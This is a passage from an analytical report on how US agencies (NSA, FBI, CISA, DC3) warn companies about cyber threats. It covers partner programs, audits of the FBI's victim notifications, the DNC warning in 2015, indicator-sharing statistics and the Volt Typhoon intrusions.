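NSA reported that the center began 2021 with fewer than ten partners and had more than 100 by December. Most of the figures below come from NSA's later annual reports. The number of exchanges for 2023 is Adamski's estimate for the year before an interview in early 2024.

| Year | Partners | Companies enrolled in free services | Exchanges with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
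| 2021 | more than 100 | 40 (DNS trial only) | thousands |
| 2022 | more than 300 | more than 150 | more than 10,000 |
| 2023 | more than 750 | more than 600 | about 30,000 |
| 2024 | more than 1,300 | 1,000 | about 35,000 |

Most of this growth probably came from contractors that signed up for free services. If every enrolled company counts as a partner, the center had about 150 other partners in both 2022 and 2023, and about 300 in 2024. The 2023 total also includes relationships with government bodies. A company that only filters its web traffic through the NSA's provider may never speak to an analyst, so 1,300 is not the number of companies in regular contact with the agency.

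The figures are also inconsistent. Adamski told SIGNAL Media in early 2024 that the center had 350 collaboration channels, but gave the number as 800 in March. The number is unlikely to have more than doubled so quickly, so Adamski may have been counting different things. The term "exchange" is also vague, since it could mean a warning that stopped a theft or a message saying that the previous warning wasn't useful.

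Even 1,000 enrolled companies are at most about 1% of the defense industrial base. That small share matters less if the NSA has enrolled the most important suppliers. In 2023 it focused its outreach on suppliers that support American forces in the Indo-Pacific, work related to the war in Ukraine, and the Pentagon's most important weapons. But hackers can also reach a larger company through an overlooked subcontractor, and the public totals do not show how many important suppliers remain outside the program.

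The NSA has better evidence of how well the center works than it can publish. Adamski said in 2022 that the center tracks its performance monthly and quarterly, asks partners for feedback, and learns from signals intelligence how adversaries react. An intercept of hackers complaining that a tool had stopped working would be much stronger evidence than a partner count, but releasing it could expose the source. The public therefore has to rely on the agency's own assessment.

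Fewer figures are public for the period after 2024, as the agency began to lose staff. The NSA aimed to reduce its civilian workforce by about 2,000 by the end of 2025, according to Defense One's *At NSA, a leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten operations and morale* (2025). It had lacked a permanent director since April of that year. An NSA spokesperson said the agency remained "unwavering" in its intelligence and cybersecurity missions. The staffing target covers the whole agency and does not show how many people the center lost.

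Cuts would probably affect the center's exchanges with large companies more than its services for small contractors. Commercial providers do much of the work for small contractors, and NSA was still offering all four free services in mid-2026. The exchanges with large companies rely more on specialists who have followed a particular hacking group for years, and the agency cannot quickly replace them.

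## How does the FBI keep in touch with companies, and do its warnings get through?

The NSA protects most companies indirectly, for example through a cloud provider's detection rule. When foreign hackers are inside a company's network, the FBI is often the one to tell the company. The bureau has 56 field offices, so an agent can usually visit in person, and it can investigate the intrusion both as a crime and as espionage. Between incidents, it reaches companies through written alerts, two large membership programs and coordinators in its field offices.

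### Written alerts

The FBI's written alerts reach the most people. A FLASH report gives technical details of a current threat, often including indicators of compromise, while a Private Industry Notification usually describes a type of attack in more general terms. The FBI also signs joint advisories with agencies such as the NSA and CISA. It publishes some alerts and restricts others to particular readers.

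In a cyber strategy published in September 2026, the FBI promised automated systems that would cut the delay between detecting a threat and notifying partners "from days to hours, and from hours to minutes". These systems can deliver warnings faster, but they cannot speed up another agency's decision to release a secret indicator.

### InfraGard

InfraGard is the FBI's broadest membership program. It began in 1996, when the Cleveland field office met local industry representatives to discuss how to prevent and investigate attacks on computer systems. By 2001, all 56 field offices were taking part and the program had 475 member organizations, according to Route Fifty's *FBI partners with private sector on security* (2001).

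People now join InfraGard as individuals. The FBI's fact sheet *InfraGard* (2022) lists security managers, executives, IT specialists, emergency managers and government officials among the members. *Government Technology* reports that membership is free and anyone can apply, but that the FBI vets applicants and particularly recruits people who own, run or guard critical infrastructure. According to *InfraGard* (2022), members can use a secure website to read FBI and Homeland Security alerts, intelligence bulletins and vulnerability assessments, and to message each other.

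More than 70 local InfraGard chapters hold meetings and training events with their nearest FBI field offices. Each chapter is an independent nonprofit, and the InfraGard National Members Alliance represents them all nationally. The alliance also runs councils on subjects that affect several industries, including one on AI.

InfraGard's membership size is unclear. Press reports in 2022 put it at more than 80,000, but by March 2025 the InfraGard National Members Alliance claimed only "over 30,000 members". The two figures may cover different groups, since members do not have to join a local chapter. Chapter leaders also mentioned "recertification efforts" in 2025, which may have removed inactive members.

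Much of what InfraGard members receive is education. The InfraGard National Members Alliance and the FBI held webinars that served more than 5,000 members in fiscal year 2025, according to the alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Topics included North Korean IT workers, threats to the water sector, human trafficking, cryptocurrency scams and active shooters. A webinar may help a company recognize an attack later, but it is rarely specific enough to act on as a warning.

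Members also pass information to the FBI. The alliance calls them the "eyes and ears" of law enforcement and planned a webinar for early 2026 on how to report tips and complaints.

### How a hacker joined InfraGard

In December 2022 a hacker using the name USDoD offered InfraGard's member database for sale on a criminal forum for $50,000. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022), USDoD had got in by applying for membership that November in the name of the chief executive of a major US financial company. The application gave the executive's real Social Security number, date of birth and mobile phone number, but an email address that USDoD controlled.

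The FBI approved the application in early December. The executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the bureau had never been in touch. InfraGard's website required a one-time code at login but let users receive it by email, so USDoD did not need the executive's phone. A friend then wrote a short program that downloaded every member's details through the site's directory functions.

The seller claimed to have records of 87,000 users and 47,000 email addresses, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI InfraGard database stolen and offered for sale on cybercrime forum* (2022). Most of the fields for Social Security numbers and birth dates were empty, which limited the damage. The false identity was probably more dangerous than the data. USDoD said the plan was to keep messaging other executives while posing as the chief executive, and the head of security at a large US technology firm confirmed receiving a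 message from the account.

The FBI said it knew of a potential false account and was looking into it. If USDoD's account is right, the bureau confirmed that the executive was suitable for membership but not that the executive had applied. A call to the phone number on the form would probably have exposed the fraud. One vetting mistake compromised the whole directory because the website gave an approved member access to everyone's details.

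In comments below the article, several readers who said they were members wrote that they had learned of the theft from the press, not the FBI. The theft also limits what the FBI can safely post on the site. With tens of thousands of members in the network, the bureau has to assume that an adversary may be reading.

### The Domestic Security Alliance Council

The Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC) is a smaller program for large companies. In November 2005, the security chiefs of ten of the 100 largest publicly traded US corporations, including Citigroup, Coca-Cola and Federal Express, met at FBI headquarters to discuss sharing intelligence. The FBI formed the council the next month, according to an archived DSAC page. HSToday's *Domestic Security Alliance Council Marks 20 Year Anniversary* (2025) says the founders wanted a domestic counterpart to a State Department council that shares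 security information with American companies abroad. The Department of Homeland Security had joined by 2008 and now runs the council jointly with the FBI.

A company's most senior US security executive has to submit its application to DSAC. Under an older set of entry terms, DSAC preferred companies with $1 billion in annual revenue and their own intelligence team. The current form puts more emphasis on how a company manages physical and cyber risks and helps protect critical infrastructure. A small supplier with valuable secrets but no security chief would still struggle to qualify.

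DSAC (2023) reports that the council had more than 700 member companies, and it has more than 800 today. HSToday reports that the members employ more than 35 million people and that each company has designated contacts at the FBI and Homeland Security. DSAC therefore meets the definition of a standing liaison more clearly than InfraGard's website does. Members also receive threat analysis, webinars and invitations to conferences. A program office of FBI and Homeland Security employees connects them with the FBI's leaders.

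### Has either program stopped an attack?

There appears to be no public case in which a warning sent through InfraGard or DSAC stopped an attack. The "Stories of Impact" section of the InfraGard National Members Alliance's 2025 report covers webinars, training, leadership events and the plan to encourage tips. In testimonials that DSAC published, a security chief at the chemical company BASF credits a local FBI coordinator with finding agents to speak at an internal conference. Another member got advice from other companies on facility security spending.

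The programs may have successes that nobody has published. But DSAC printed an anonymous testimonial about advice on buildings, and an anonymous account of a warning that worked would have been far better publicity.

The FBI justifies InfraGard mainly by the knowledge and relationships it provides. InfraGard's *Partnership is our key resource* says the program gives the bureau "a rich source of actionable intelligence" and argues that members who use it regularly become better at finding weaknesses and planning for incidents. That is plausible, although members who regularly attend security briefings were probably more careful to begin with.

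InfraGard members disagree about how useful it is. One anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article wrote that, to their knowledge, InfraGard's information had never "helped any organization get ahead of any threats". Another valued the informal messages between members, which often arrived before the news did. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but these suggest that the people a member meets may matter more than the bulletins.

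### Coordinators and reorganizations

Private sector coordinators in the FBI's field offices work with InfraGard's chapters and can direct a company to the right specialist within the bureau. At headquarters, the Office of Private Sector oversees the FBI's relations with businesses.

The reorganizations of 2025 and 2026 seem to have left most of this structure in place. By May 2026 the Office of Private Sector was part of a larger Engagement Office, according to DSAC, and its head, Gretchen Burrier, still co-chaired the council's executive group. The coordinators took part in InfraGard's regional meetings in June 2025. In February 2025, however, the Justice Department closed the Foreign Influence Task Force, which had dealt with social media platforms.

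In the September 2026 strategy, the FBI committed to strengthening InfraGard and two specialized groups. The National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance is a nonprofit where companies, academics and law enforcement share confidential information about cybercrime. The National Defense Cyber Alliance exchanges threat intelligence with defense contractors that hold security clearances. The strategy also keeps joint advisories.

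The strategy does not mention DSAC, but this may mean little, because the strategy covers the Cyber Division and DSAC belongs to the Office of Private Sector. The council had scheduled votes on new members through November 2026.

The FBI is also putting more effort into meeting executives before a crisis. It plans to expand three programs: one brings companies' information security chiefs to headquarters, another holds regional meetings through the field offices, and the third builds relationships between the Cyber Division's leaders and their counterparts in industry. Every field office is to have a coordinator for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places like power plants.

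It is less certain whether the FBI has enough people for all this. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI Cyber Division deputy director departs for anti-ransomware firm* (2025) described that departure as part of a broader loss of cyber leaders across the government. Budget proposals for fiscal year 2026 would have cut the FBI's spending by $560 million, but they covered the whole bureau and do not show what happened to the staff who work with companies.

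### How the FBI tells a victim

Victim notifications are narrower than any of these channels. Many organizations learn of a break-in only when the bureau tells them. The Justice Department inspector general's 2019 *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Cyber Victim Notification Process* describes the process.

At the time of the audit, if the NSA told the FBI that hackers had entered a manufacturer's network, the report went to CyWatch, a unit that coordinated the FBI's response to cyber incidents. CyWatch rated the severity and sent the case to a supervisor at headquarters who specialized in that threat. If the supervisor decided to notify the manufacturer, CyWatch assigned the job to the nearest field office. Agents there could call, email or visit, and they preferred to visit if they had no existing relationship with the company.

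Agents often asked the manufacturer for its network logs and for permission to watch the hackers on its systems, so a notification was both a service to the victim and a chance to gather intelligence. The manufacturer did not have to cooperate unless the FBI had a subpoena or other legal order. FBI policy required agents to consider notifying a victim even when doing so might interfere with an investigation, but it did not require them to notify the victim.

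The FBI's definition of a victim can also leave some affected people without a warning. Documents that EPIC (2017), a privacy group, obtained through a lawsuit show that the FBI notifies the owner or operator of the hacked computer. Until January 2020, if someone hacked a county's election equipment, the bureau told the county but not necessarily the state. It then changed its policy to require notice to a state's chief election official, The Washington Times (2020) reported. A company that keeps its data on another firm's hacked server could also go unwarned, since the other firm operates the server.

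### What the inspector general found

The auditors interviewed 51 FBI officials, visited six field offices and heard from 14 organizations that had received notifications, including companies, universities, public utilities and government bodies. They also spoke to the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. The audit covered about 20,000 entries in Cyber Guardian, the FBI's system for tracking notifications, from November 2014 to December 2017.

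Seven of the 14 organizations had received at least one notification too late, or with too little detail, to respond meaningfully to the attack. One heard about an intrusion nine months after it happened. The agent's information was thorough, but the company had trouble finding logs that old and had to hire an outside firm. In another case the FBI notified the wrong person.

Agents told the auditors that a useful notification needs four things:

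- the internet addresses that the attack affected
- the date or range of dates on which it happened
- details that the victim can search for in its logs
- an unclassified tear line

An FBI agent who found a victim in another city would ask the local office to make the notification, but some requests included so little detail that the local agent could not explain the problem to the victim. FBI officials blamed classification for many of the delays and missing details, because reports from other agencies were almost always classified secret or above. Other agencies also delayed some notifications by withholding the victim's name.

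The sample of 14 is too small to give a reliable failure rate, and the auditors did not describe it as random. It also includes only organizations the FBI had notified. Even so, half is a high proportion, and FBI staff at headquarters and in the field acknowledged that timeliness was a problem.

Most of the organizations thought highly of the FBI, and only four were dissatisfied overall. Thirteen said they shared information with their local field office on their own initiative. Agents said a company official is much more likely to take a call from someone they already know. These accounts are better evidence for standing liaison than the membership programs' testimonials, though they concern relationships with field offices rather than InfraGard or DSAC in particular.

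The bureau's records were too poor to show whether it had notified every victim. In at least 61 entries, the recorded date of the notification was earlier than the date anyone observed the incident, which is impossible. Agents could label a request as a victim notification so that CyWatch would record it, but 29 of the 31 field agents the auditors asked did not use the label, and five had never heard of it. In one national security case, auditors identified 44 notifications but found only about a third of them in Cyber Guardian. CyWatch said it had not fully entered national security cases until the end of 2015. Because of such gaps, the auditors could not calculate how long the FBI usually took to warn a victim.

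Intelligence gathering was one reason the records were missing. When an agent registered an organization as a victim in a criminal case, the FBI sent it a letter about its legal rights. One agent avoided registering victims for fear that the letter would upset a fragile agreement to let the bureau monitor their systems.

The inspector general made 13 recommendations. Twelve were for the FBI, which agreed to all of them in December 2018. It promised to set minimum requirements for the content of notifications, train agents to record victims properly and work with the NSA to get unclassified information faster. The auditors had asked for standards on timeliness, where appropriate, but the FBI offered only "additional guidance", which could be much weaker than a deadline. The remaining recommendation concerned guidelines for treating cybercrime victims. The Justice Department objected to its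 wording but did not oppose reviewing the guidelines.

The Associated Press looked for people whom the FBI might have missed. It obtained a list of more than 500 US-based targets whose Gmail accounts a Russian hacking group had tried to enter in 2015 and 2016. Reporters interviewed nearly 80 of them and found two who had learned of the attempts from the FBI, according to Talking Points Memo's *FBI Failed To Alert Victims Of Russia-Linked Group's Email Hacking Attempts*. This suggests that the 14 organizations in the audit were luckier than many other targets. It does not show how often the FBI misses a company with an intruder in its network, because the hackers targeted individuals' accounts and some attempts may have failed.

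### The call to the Democratic National Committee

In September 2015, an FBI agent called the main switchboard of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party's national operations. Russian hackers were inside the DNC's network. The switchboard transferred the agent to the help desk, which passed the call to Yared Tamene, a contractor who was the DNC's IT director. Tamene described what followed under oath in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017).

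The agent asked Tamene to look for traffic to a web address with a particular ending, but did not say when the traffic occurred, which computer sent it or which internet address received it. The agent called the suspected intruders "the Dukes", security researchers' name for a Russian group. Tamene's team found one article about the Dukes, searched the DNC's logs and found nothing. Tamene did not recall realizing at that stage that the Dukes were Russian.

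The agent also asked the DNC to investigate quietly so that any intruders would not notice. Tamene therefore kept the matter out of email and told his supervisor only in person or by phone. The advice was sensible if hackers were reading the DNC's messages, but it also meant that a warning about a foreign intelligence service moved up the organization by word of mouth.

The agent kept calling or texting at least once a month. His information came from other intelligence agencies and was about three weeks to a month old when it reached Tamene, who found it "frustrating in how redacted it was". In December the team began to suspect that the DNC's firewall was not recording the right traffic. Tamene and two engineers met the agent in person in January 2016. The DNC bought a new firewall, which arrived in February and started monitoring in March. The DNC found evidence of the intrusion in April,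 about seven months after the agent's first call.

Accounts differ on how seriously Tamene took the first call. Eric Lipton, a New York Times reporter who investigated the case, said in WBUR's *Inside The Russian Campaign To Hack The U.S. Election* (2016) that Tamene did not believe the caller was really from the FBI. Tamene testified that he searched the logs immediately afterward and rated the level of concern at four or five out of ten. These accounts could both be true, since he could have doubted the caller and still checked. In an internal memo quoted in Graham Cluley's *The shocking failure in how the FBI warned the DNC*, Tamene reported that the FBI thought the DNC had "at least one compromised computer on its network".

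The warning was correct and named the right organization, but the DNC's staff could not find the intruder with what the agent gave them. Tamene knew of no earlier contact between the FBI and the DNC on cybersecurity, so the agent had nobody to ask for. A standing liaison would probably have got the call to a senior official sooner, and that official might have paid for outside investigators in the autumn, but the liaison would not have supplied the missing dates and addresses. Earlier action might not have prevented the 2016 leak of the DNC's emails, because a second Russian group broke in separately that April and stole them.

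The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the FBI's "victim-driven" approach of relying on the DNC for information had hindered parts of the FBI's investigation, CyberScoop reported. An agency that waits for a victim's help will make little progress if the victim cannot find the intruder. The FBI could have pressed harder by sending an agent to the DNC's offices in the first week or asking to speak to its most senior executive.

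By 2020 the bureau had changed its practice. FBI officials told WIRED that agents were now told to warn senior executives so that the problem would not "get ignored or buried", according to an extract in Slashdot's *The FBI Botches Its DNC Hack Warning In 2016*. The officials did not admit to a failure in the DNC case, but security professionals who respond to intrusions agreed that warnings were arriving faster and reaching more senior people. The FBI still calls some organizations with little security staff, such as a small Massachusetts utility, which it phoned in 2023 about Chinese hackers.

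In the September 2026 strategy, the FBI promises to notify victims directly and to build relationships in advance so that it "will know the right points of contact", which would address the misdirected call. The strategy sets no deadline for telling a victim and has no figures on how many victims the FBI notifies or how quickly, so an outsider cannot tell how much has improved since the audit.

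## What do CISA's and the Pentagon's channels add?

CISA depends heavily on what companies and other agencies tell it. It is less likely than the NSA to learn a foreign government's plans, but many of its warnings contain nothing secret, so it can send them to companies with no staff who hold security clearances. It has three main channels: a planning group called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a service that warns organizations before ransomware locks their files, and an automated feed of indicators of compromise. The Pentagon's cyber crime center, DC3, runs a separate program for defense contractors.

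### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA launched the collaborative in August 2021, after Congress authorized a joint office for planning cyber defense. It brings together federal agencies, infrastructure operators, and technology and security companies, and also works with foreign governments. Clayton Romans, an associate director of the collaborative, wrote in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* that any critical infrastructure organization was welcome to take part.

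Much of the group's work is planning. In a tabletop exercise, members talk through an imagined attack and work out who would need to know about it and who could stop it. They may then write a plan, public guidance, or a risk assessment for an industry.

The collaborative also responds to real attacks. In December 2021, hackers began exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a software library that many applications use. According to GAO, federal members collected indicators of compromise from infrastructure companies and distributed them to others. The indicators came too late for the first victims, but other companies could use them to search their own networks. GAO cites the case as an example of sharing and does not report how many companies found an intruder.

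The group's AI branch has focused on working with leading AI companies on cyber defense. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises on attacks against AI systems, with participants from companies, US agencies and other countries. The exercises were meant to identify information that companies would need to share in an attack on an AI system but might not report in an ordinary cyberattack. CISA used them to develop a playbook, released in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents. The playbook can save time in the first hours of an attack, but only once someone has noticed the attack and reported it.

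CISA's place in the government's AI work is now uncertain. According to Horizon, a June 2026 executive order gave it several tasks, including helping infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools and, in some cases, frontier models. In October 2026, CISA and the NSA led the writing of voluntary guidance for frontier AI companies on securing the isolated environments where they test models (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). But CISA had no visible role in the White House's new AI task force, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

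The collaborative lost most of its support staff in July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported that the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract in time, and that the number of contractors from the technology firm ICF fell from more than 100 to 10. The group had few federal employees, so contractors had done much of its daily work, such as writing memos, arranging meetings and keeping in touch with other agencies. A standing liaison consists largely of such routine work. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but would not say what they were.

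Contact with companies also suffered elsewhere in the agency. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Cybersecurity Dive that cuts to staff, travel and collaboration forums seemed designed to make contact "as hard as possible". A CISA employee said the people the agency should be supporting were right to no longer trust it.

The administration has conflicting plans for CISA's staffing. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people while the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 jobs. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that rebuilding the workforce would take about a year after the Senate confirmed a new director. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA still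 had an acting chief in November, when an internal memo made partnerships one of the agency's priorities.

Nobody has yet shown how much the cuts have reduced the number or quality of warnings. In an August 2026 letter published by Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026), five members of Congress wrote that little was known about the cuts' effect on CISA's programs and asked GAO to investigate.

### A call before the files are locked

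Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. The criminals often spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt or steal anything. CISA tries to warn the victim during that time through its pre-ransomware notification service.

A researcher watching a ransomware gang's server might see a hospital's computer connect to it and send a tip to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which also gets tips from infrastructure providers and threat intelligence companies. The collaborative passes the tip to CISA's field staff, who contact the hospital and explain how to remove the intruder. If the victim is abroad, CISA asks that country's cyber response team to contact the victim.

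The whole process can take less than an hour, according to SANS, a security training organization that interviewed Dave Stern of CISA in August 2025. It can be this fast partly because the tip comes from a private researcher, so CISA does not have to ask an intelligence agency for a tear line, and the hospital's engineers can see the technical details.

Romans counted a notification as a success if the victim found and removed the intruder before the criminals encrypted or stole data. CISA had notified more than 60 organizations since the start of 2023, in sectors including energy, health care, water and education, and had confirmed that "many of them" removed the intruder in time. A notification that meets this standard is an actionable warning because it names one organization, arrives before most of the harm and leads to a change that CISA has checked. But a success rate can't be calculated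 from "many," and some victims might have found the intruder without the warning.

By August 2025, CISA had sent more than 4,300 notifications since late 2022 and estimated that they might have prevented $9 billion in economic damage, or about $2.1 million per notification. The estimate would be too high if it assumed that every notification stopped an attack, because some victims may have ignored the warning and some intruders might never have encrypted anything. Both figures are cumulative, so they do not show how the number of notifications changed from year to year.

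The pace may well have slowed since then. *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape* (Whittaker, 2026) lists the agency's counter-ransomware initiative among the programs that suffered from the loss of staff.

The service only partly supports the case for standing liaison. CISA needs a lasting relationship with the researchers because they have to know where to send a tip and trust the agency to use it. But the hospital may never have heard from CISA before. The FBI's first call to the Democratic National Committee also went to a stranger, and it achieved little for months. CISA's calls probably do better because its staff can give the victim usable details and specific instructions.

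The same service would be harder to run against foreign spies. A ransomware gang uses tools and servers that many researchers track, but a careful spy may log in with a stolen password and use the system's own software, which would leave researchers much less to notice.

### Automated indicator sharing

CISA created Automated Indicator Sharing in 2016 to pass technical traces between organizations without waiting for people to read them. Participation is free and voluntary. If a bank's security software finds a malicious file, it can send the file's fingerprint to CISA in a standard format. CISA's system checks the submission for personal information, refers doubtful cases to a human reviewer and removes the bank's name. It then sends the fingerprint to other participants, whose software can block the file.

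The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has audited the system repeatedly. The figures below come from the 2025 audit, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, and cover indicators and "defensive measures", which are ways to detect or block a threat.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
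| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Single participants caused the two largest swings in the volume of items shared. Volume collapsed in 2022 after a federal agency that had shared about 9 million items stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined that March. The platform supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies.

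The recovery is even weaker than these percentages suggest. The platform added about 4.4 million items to each collection, probably largely the same ones, so the 2024 total may count millions twice. Without the platform's contributions, the total would have been about 1.5 million, only modestly above the previous year's.

In an earlier audit, which The Record reported in 2024, the inspector general blamed the fall in participation partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that supply data. That September, CISA began developing one, but a year later the inspector general still considered its outreach inadequate.

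Participants may also have left because much of what they received was irrelevant. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made "limited progress" in improving the quality of the information. CISA officials later told the auditors that organizations had less trouble with the volume of indicators than with picking out the ones that mattered to their industry. An industry sharing center had made a similar complaint to GAO. The feed is fast and open to anyone who joins, but a power company may receive thousands of indicators without being told which ones are relevant to it. CISA now scores each item to help participants filter the feed.

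The inspector general's auditors asked 135 organizations for their views on the system, and only ten replied, all of them private. Those participants found it useful, but this is weak evidence because organizations that like a service are probably more willing to answer questions about it.

The system costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. That may overstate the cost of reaching each organization, since some participants are industry centers that can pass the indicators on to their members. CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to end the service and would finish evaluating its costs and benefits by June 30, 2026. The evaluation was meant to guide a decision if the 2015 sharing law expired.

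CISA shut down its classified version, Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, in December 2023. The program compared traffic on companies' networks with indicators, some of them classified. It had only about 15 participants in October 2022, and in 2023 it shared 2,315 classified indicators and measures with a few infrastructure companies. CISA ended it after deciding that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their presumed successes justified. The agency shared none in 2024, although almost 2,000 people in the private sector held active clearances through the department's programs that year.

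Secret indicators can still be useful, since the NSA's filtering service for defense contractors relies partly on them. But CISA's experience suggests that giving companies clearances and classified data is a poor investment if few join.

### DC3's program for defense contractors

DC3 runs the Defense Industrial Base Collaborative Information Sharing Environment, which receives the incident reports that defense contractors must submit. Because these reports are mandatory, the system cannot lose most of its information when one voluntary supplier leaves, which is an advantage over CISA's automated system.

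The program also lets contractors' employees upload suspicious attachments to a DC3 website for automatic analysis. Results are ready in less than 15 minutes, the Pentagon told GAO, so the contractor may still have time to delete the file.

Public advisories can take far longer. CISA responded to an intrusion at a defense organization from November 2021 to January 2022 and published an advisory on the hackers' methods in October 2022. It may have warned other contractors privately before then, but a company that relied on the public advisory would have waited about nine months after the response ended.

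The program produced 1,296 threat reports and 170,503 indicators in 2025, according to DC3's 2025 annual report. DC3 calls the indicators "actionable", but it does not count how many contractors acted on them. The slides from the August 2026 AFCEA event list 131,000 indicators for fiscal year 2025, which overlaps calendar year 2025 by nine months. Either the last three months of 2025 were much busier than the same months of 2024, or DC3 counted indicators differently for the two figures.

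More than 450 new indicators a day is too many for a small contractor to read, so its software would have to process them. DC3 is building a platform for this using MISP, a widely used system for sharing threat information automatically. The platform could have the same problem as CISA's feed if contractors cannot tell which indicators matter to them, though the indicators should at least be more relevant because its members all work in defense.

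DC3's analysts also meet individual companies to discuss threats in detail. They held 26 such meetings and outreach sessions in 2025, reaching at most about 2% of the program's roughly 1,300 members. For most members, the program is mainly a place to file reports and receive bulletins. The meetings are closer to what the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center offers large companies, and DC3 would need many more analysts to offer them to every member.

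### Which channels publish results?

Pre-ransomware notification has the closest thing to a published outcome, since CISA has confirmed that some notified victims removed the intruder in time. For the other three channels, agencies mostly publish counts of what they sent or organized.

| Channel | Activity made public | Results made public |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Exercises, plans and advisories | No count of attacks stopped |
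| Pre-ransomware notification | More than 4,300 notifications | "Many" early recipients removed the intruder; estimated $9 billion in damage avoided |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Participants and items shared each year | Favorable comments from ten participants |
| DC3's contractor program | Reports, indicators and meetings | No count of contractors that acted |

CISA's account of its year has a similar emphasis. HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* lists more than 1,600 publications, more than 30,000 incidents that staff assessed and 148 exercises. CISA also counted 371 million blocked malicious connections within critical infrastructure. This figure is closer to a result but has the same weakness as the NSA's count of blocked domains.

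In 2015 GAO reported that the Pentagon was monitoring how quickly it shared threat information with cleared companies, but DC3's 2025 report doesn't give a figure for this. DC3 does publish the number of flaws that owners have fixed after outside researchers reported them. It could also measure the results of its warnings by asking a sample of contractors whether the warnings helped them find or block anything.

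Of the 21 bodies that GAO interviewed for its 2023 review, 20 said strong relationships made information sharing more effective. Their opinion is encouraging for standing liaison, but it is not evidence that the shared information stopped an attack.

GAO found no outcome measures for any of the national cybersecurity plan's eight initiatives on information sharing. When the Office of the National Cyber Director objected that good measures would take years to develop, GAO replied that the government could start by asking recipients how a warning had affected their security. CISA's ransomware service supports GAO's position, because within its first months staff were confirming results with victims, such as whether a hospital had removed an intruder.

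The same method would work less well for espionage. A ransomware victim knows when it has lost its files, but a spy copies files and leaves the originals in place, so the company may never discover the theft. An agency could still ask whether the company searched its network after a warning, what it found and what it changed.

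## How did warnings about Volt Typhoon reach infrastructure companies?

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, broke into American power, water, transport and communications companies. The hackers took passwords and some technical documents but did little else, so their victims had even less to notice than most victims of spying. US agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services during a crisis or war, such as a conflict over Taiwan.

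Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021, according to Microsoft's *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques* (2023), and its targets included organizations in Guam, a US territory in the Pacific. Its hackers lived off the land, meaning they broke into systems using the systems' own tools and valid accounts, which left little malware to detect.

In a typical intrusion, the hackers exploited a flaw in a firewall or remote-access device, found an administrator's password and logged in with it. They then copied the file where a Windows network stores every user's password in scrambled form, and used their own computers to try to recover the passwords. Because people change their passwords, the hackers came back for new copies. They probably copied one victim's file from three servers over four years, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise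 and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition of a joint advisory from February 2024.

At one water utility, the hackers spent nine months moving between servers and reached one next to the control systems. Connection settings saved there could have let them into water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its behavior. The hackers took little that an ordinary spy would want, but collected diagrams of electrical and control equipment and kept checking that their access still worked. In May 2023, Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. By February 2024, the US agencies had "high confidence" that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure. China denies hacking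 American infrastructure, and there appears to be no public case in which the group has caused an outage.

### Who noticed first?

Companies seem to have noticed Volt Typhoon first. NSA's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2023), which seven agencies from five countries published on May 24, states that "private sector partners" had identified the activity. Microsoft published its own findings the same day and wrote that it had "uncovered" the hackers.

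Kristina Walter, director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a conference in July 2025 that the NSA "with private sector, with FBI, found" the hackers, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. Both accounts may be true, since Microsoft could have seen strange activity on customers' computers and the NSA could have connected it to the Chinese government. But neither has published what started the search, so an intelligence tip may have come before Microsoft's discovery. Microsoft's post directed readers to the NSA's guide for finding the hackers, so the two had almost certainly exchanged analysis before it was published, as the NSA's center does with other large companies.

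All of the warnings came late. In February 2024, the agencies reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The hackers must therefore have entered those networks by early 2019, about two years before the activity that Microsoft described.

### Why ordinary indicators were of little use

Security software can block a known malware file, but Volt Typhoon's hackers mostly typed commands that administrators also use, such as those that list a computer's drives or recent logins. A company could not block these commands without hindering its own staff. In some cases, the hackers may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to look unusual.

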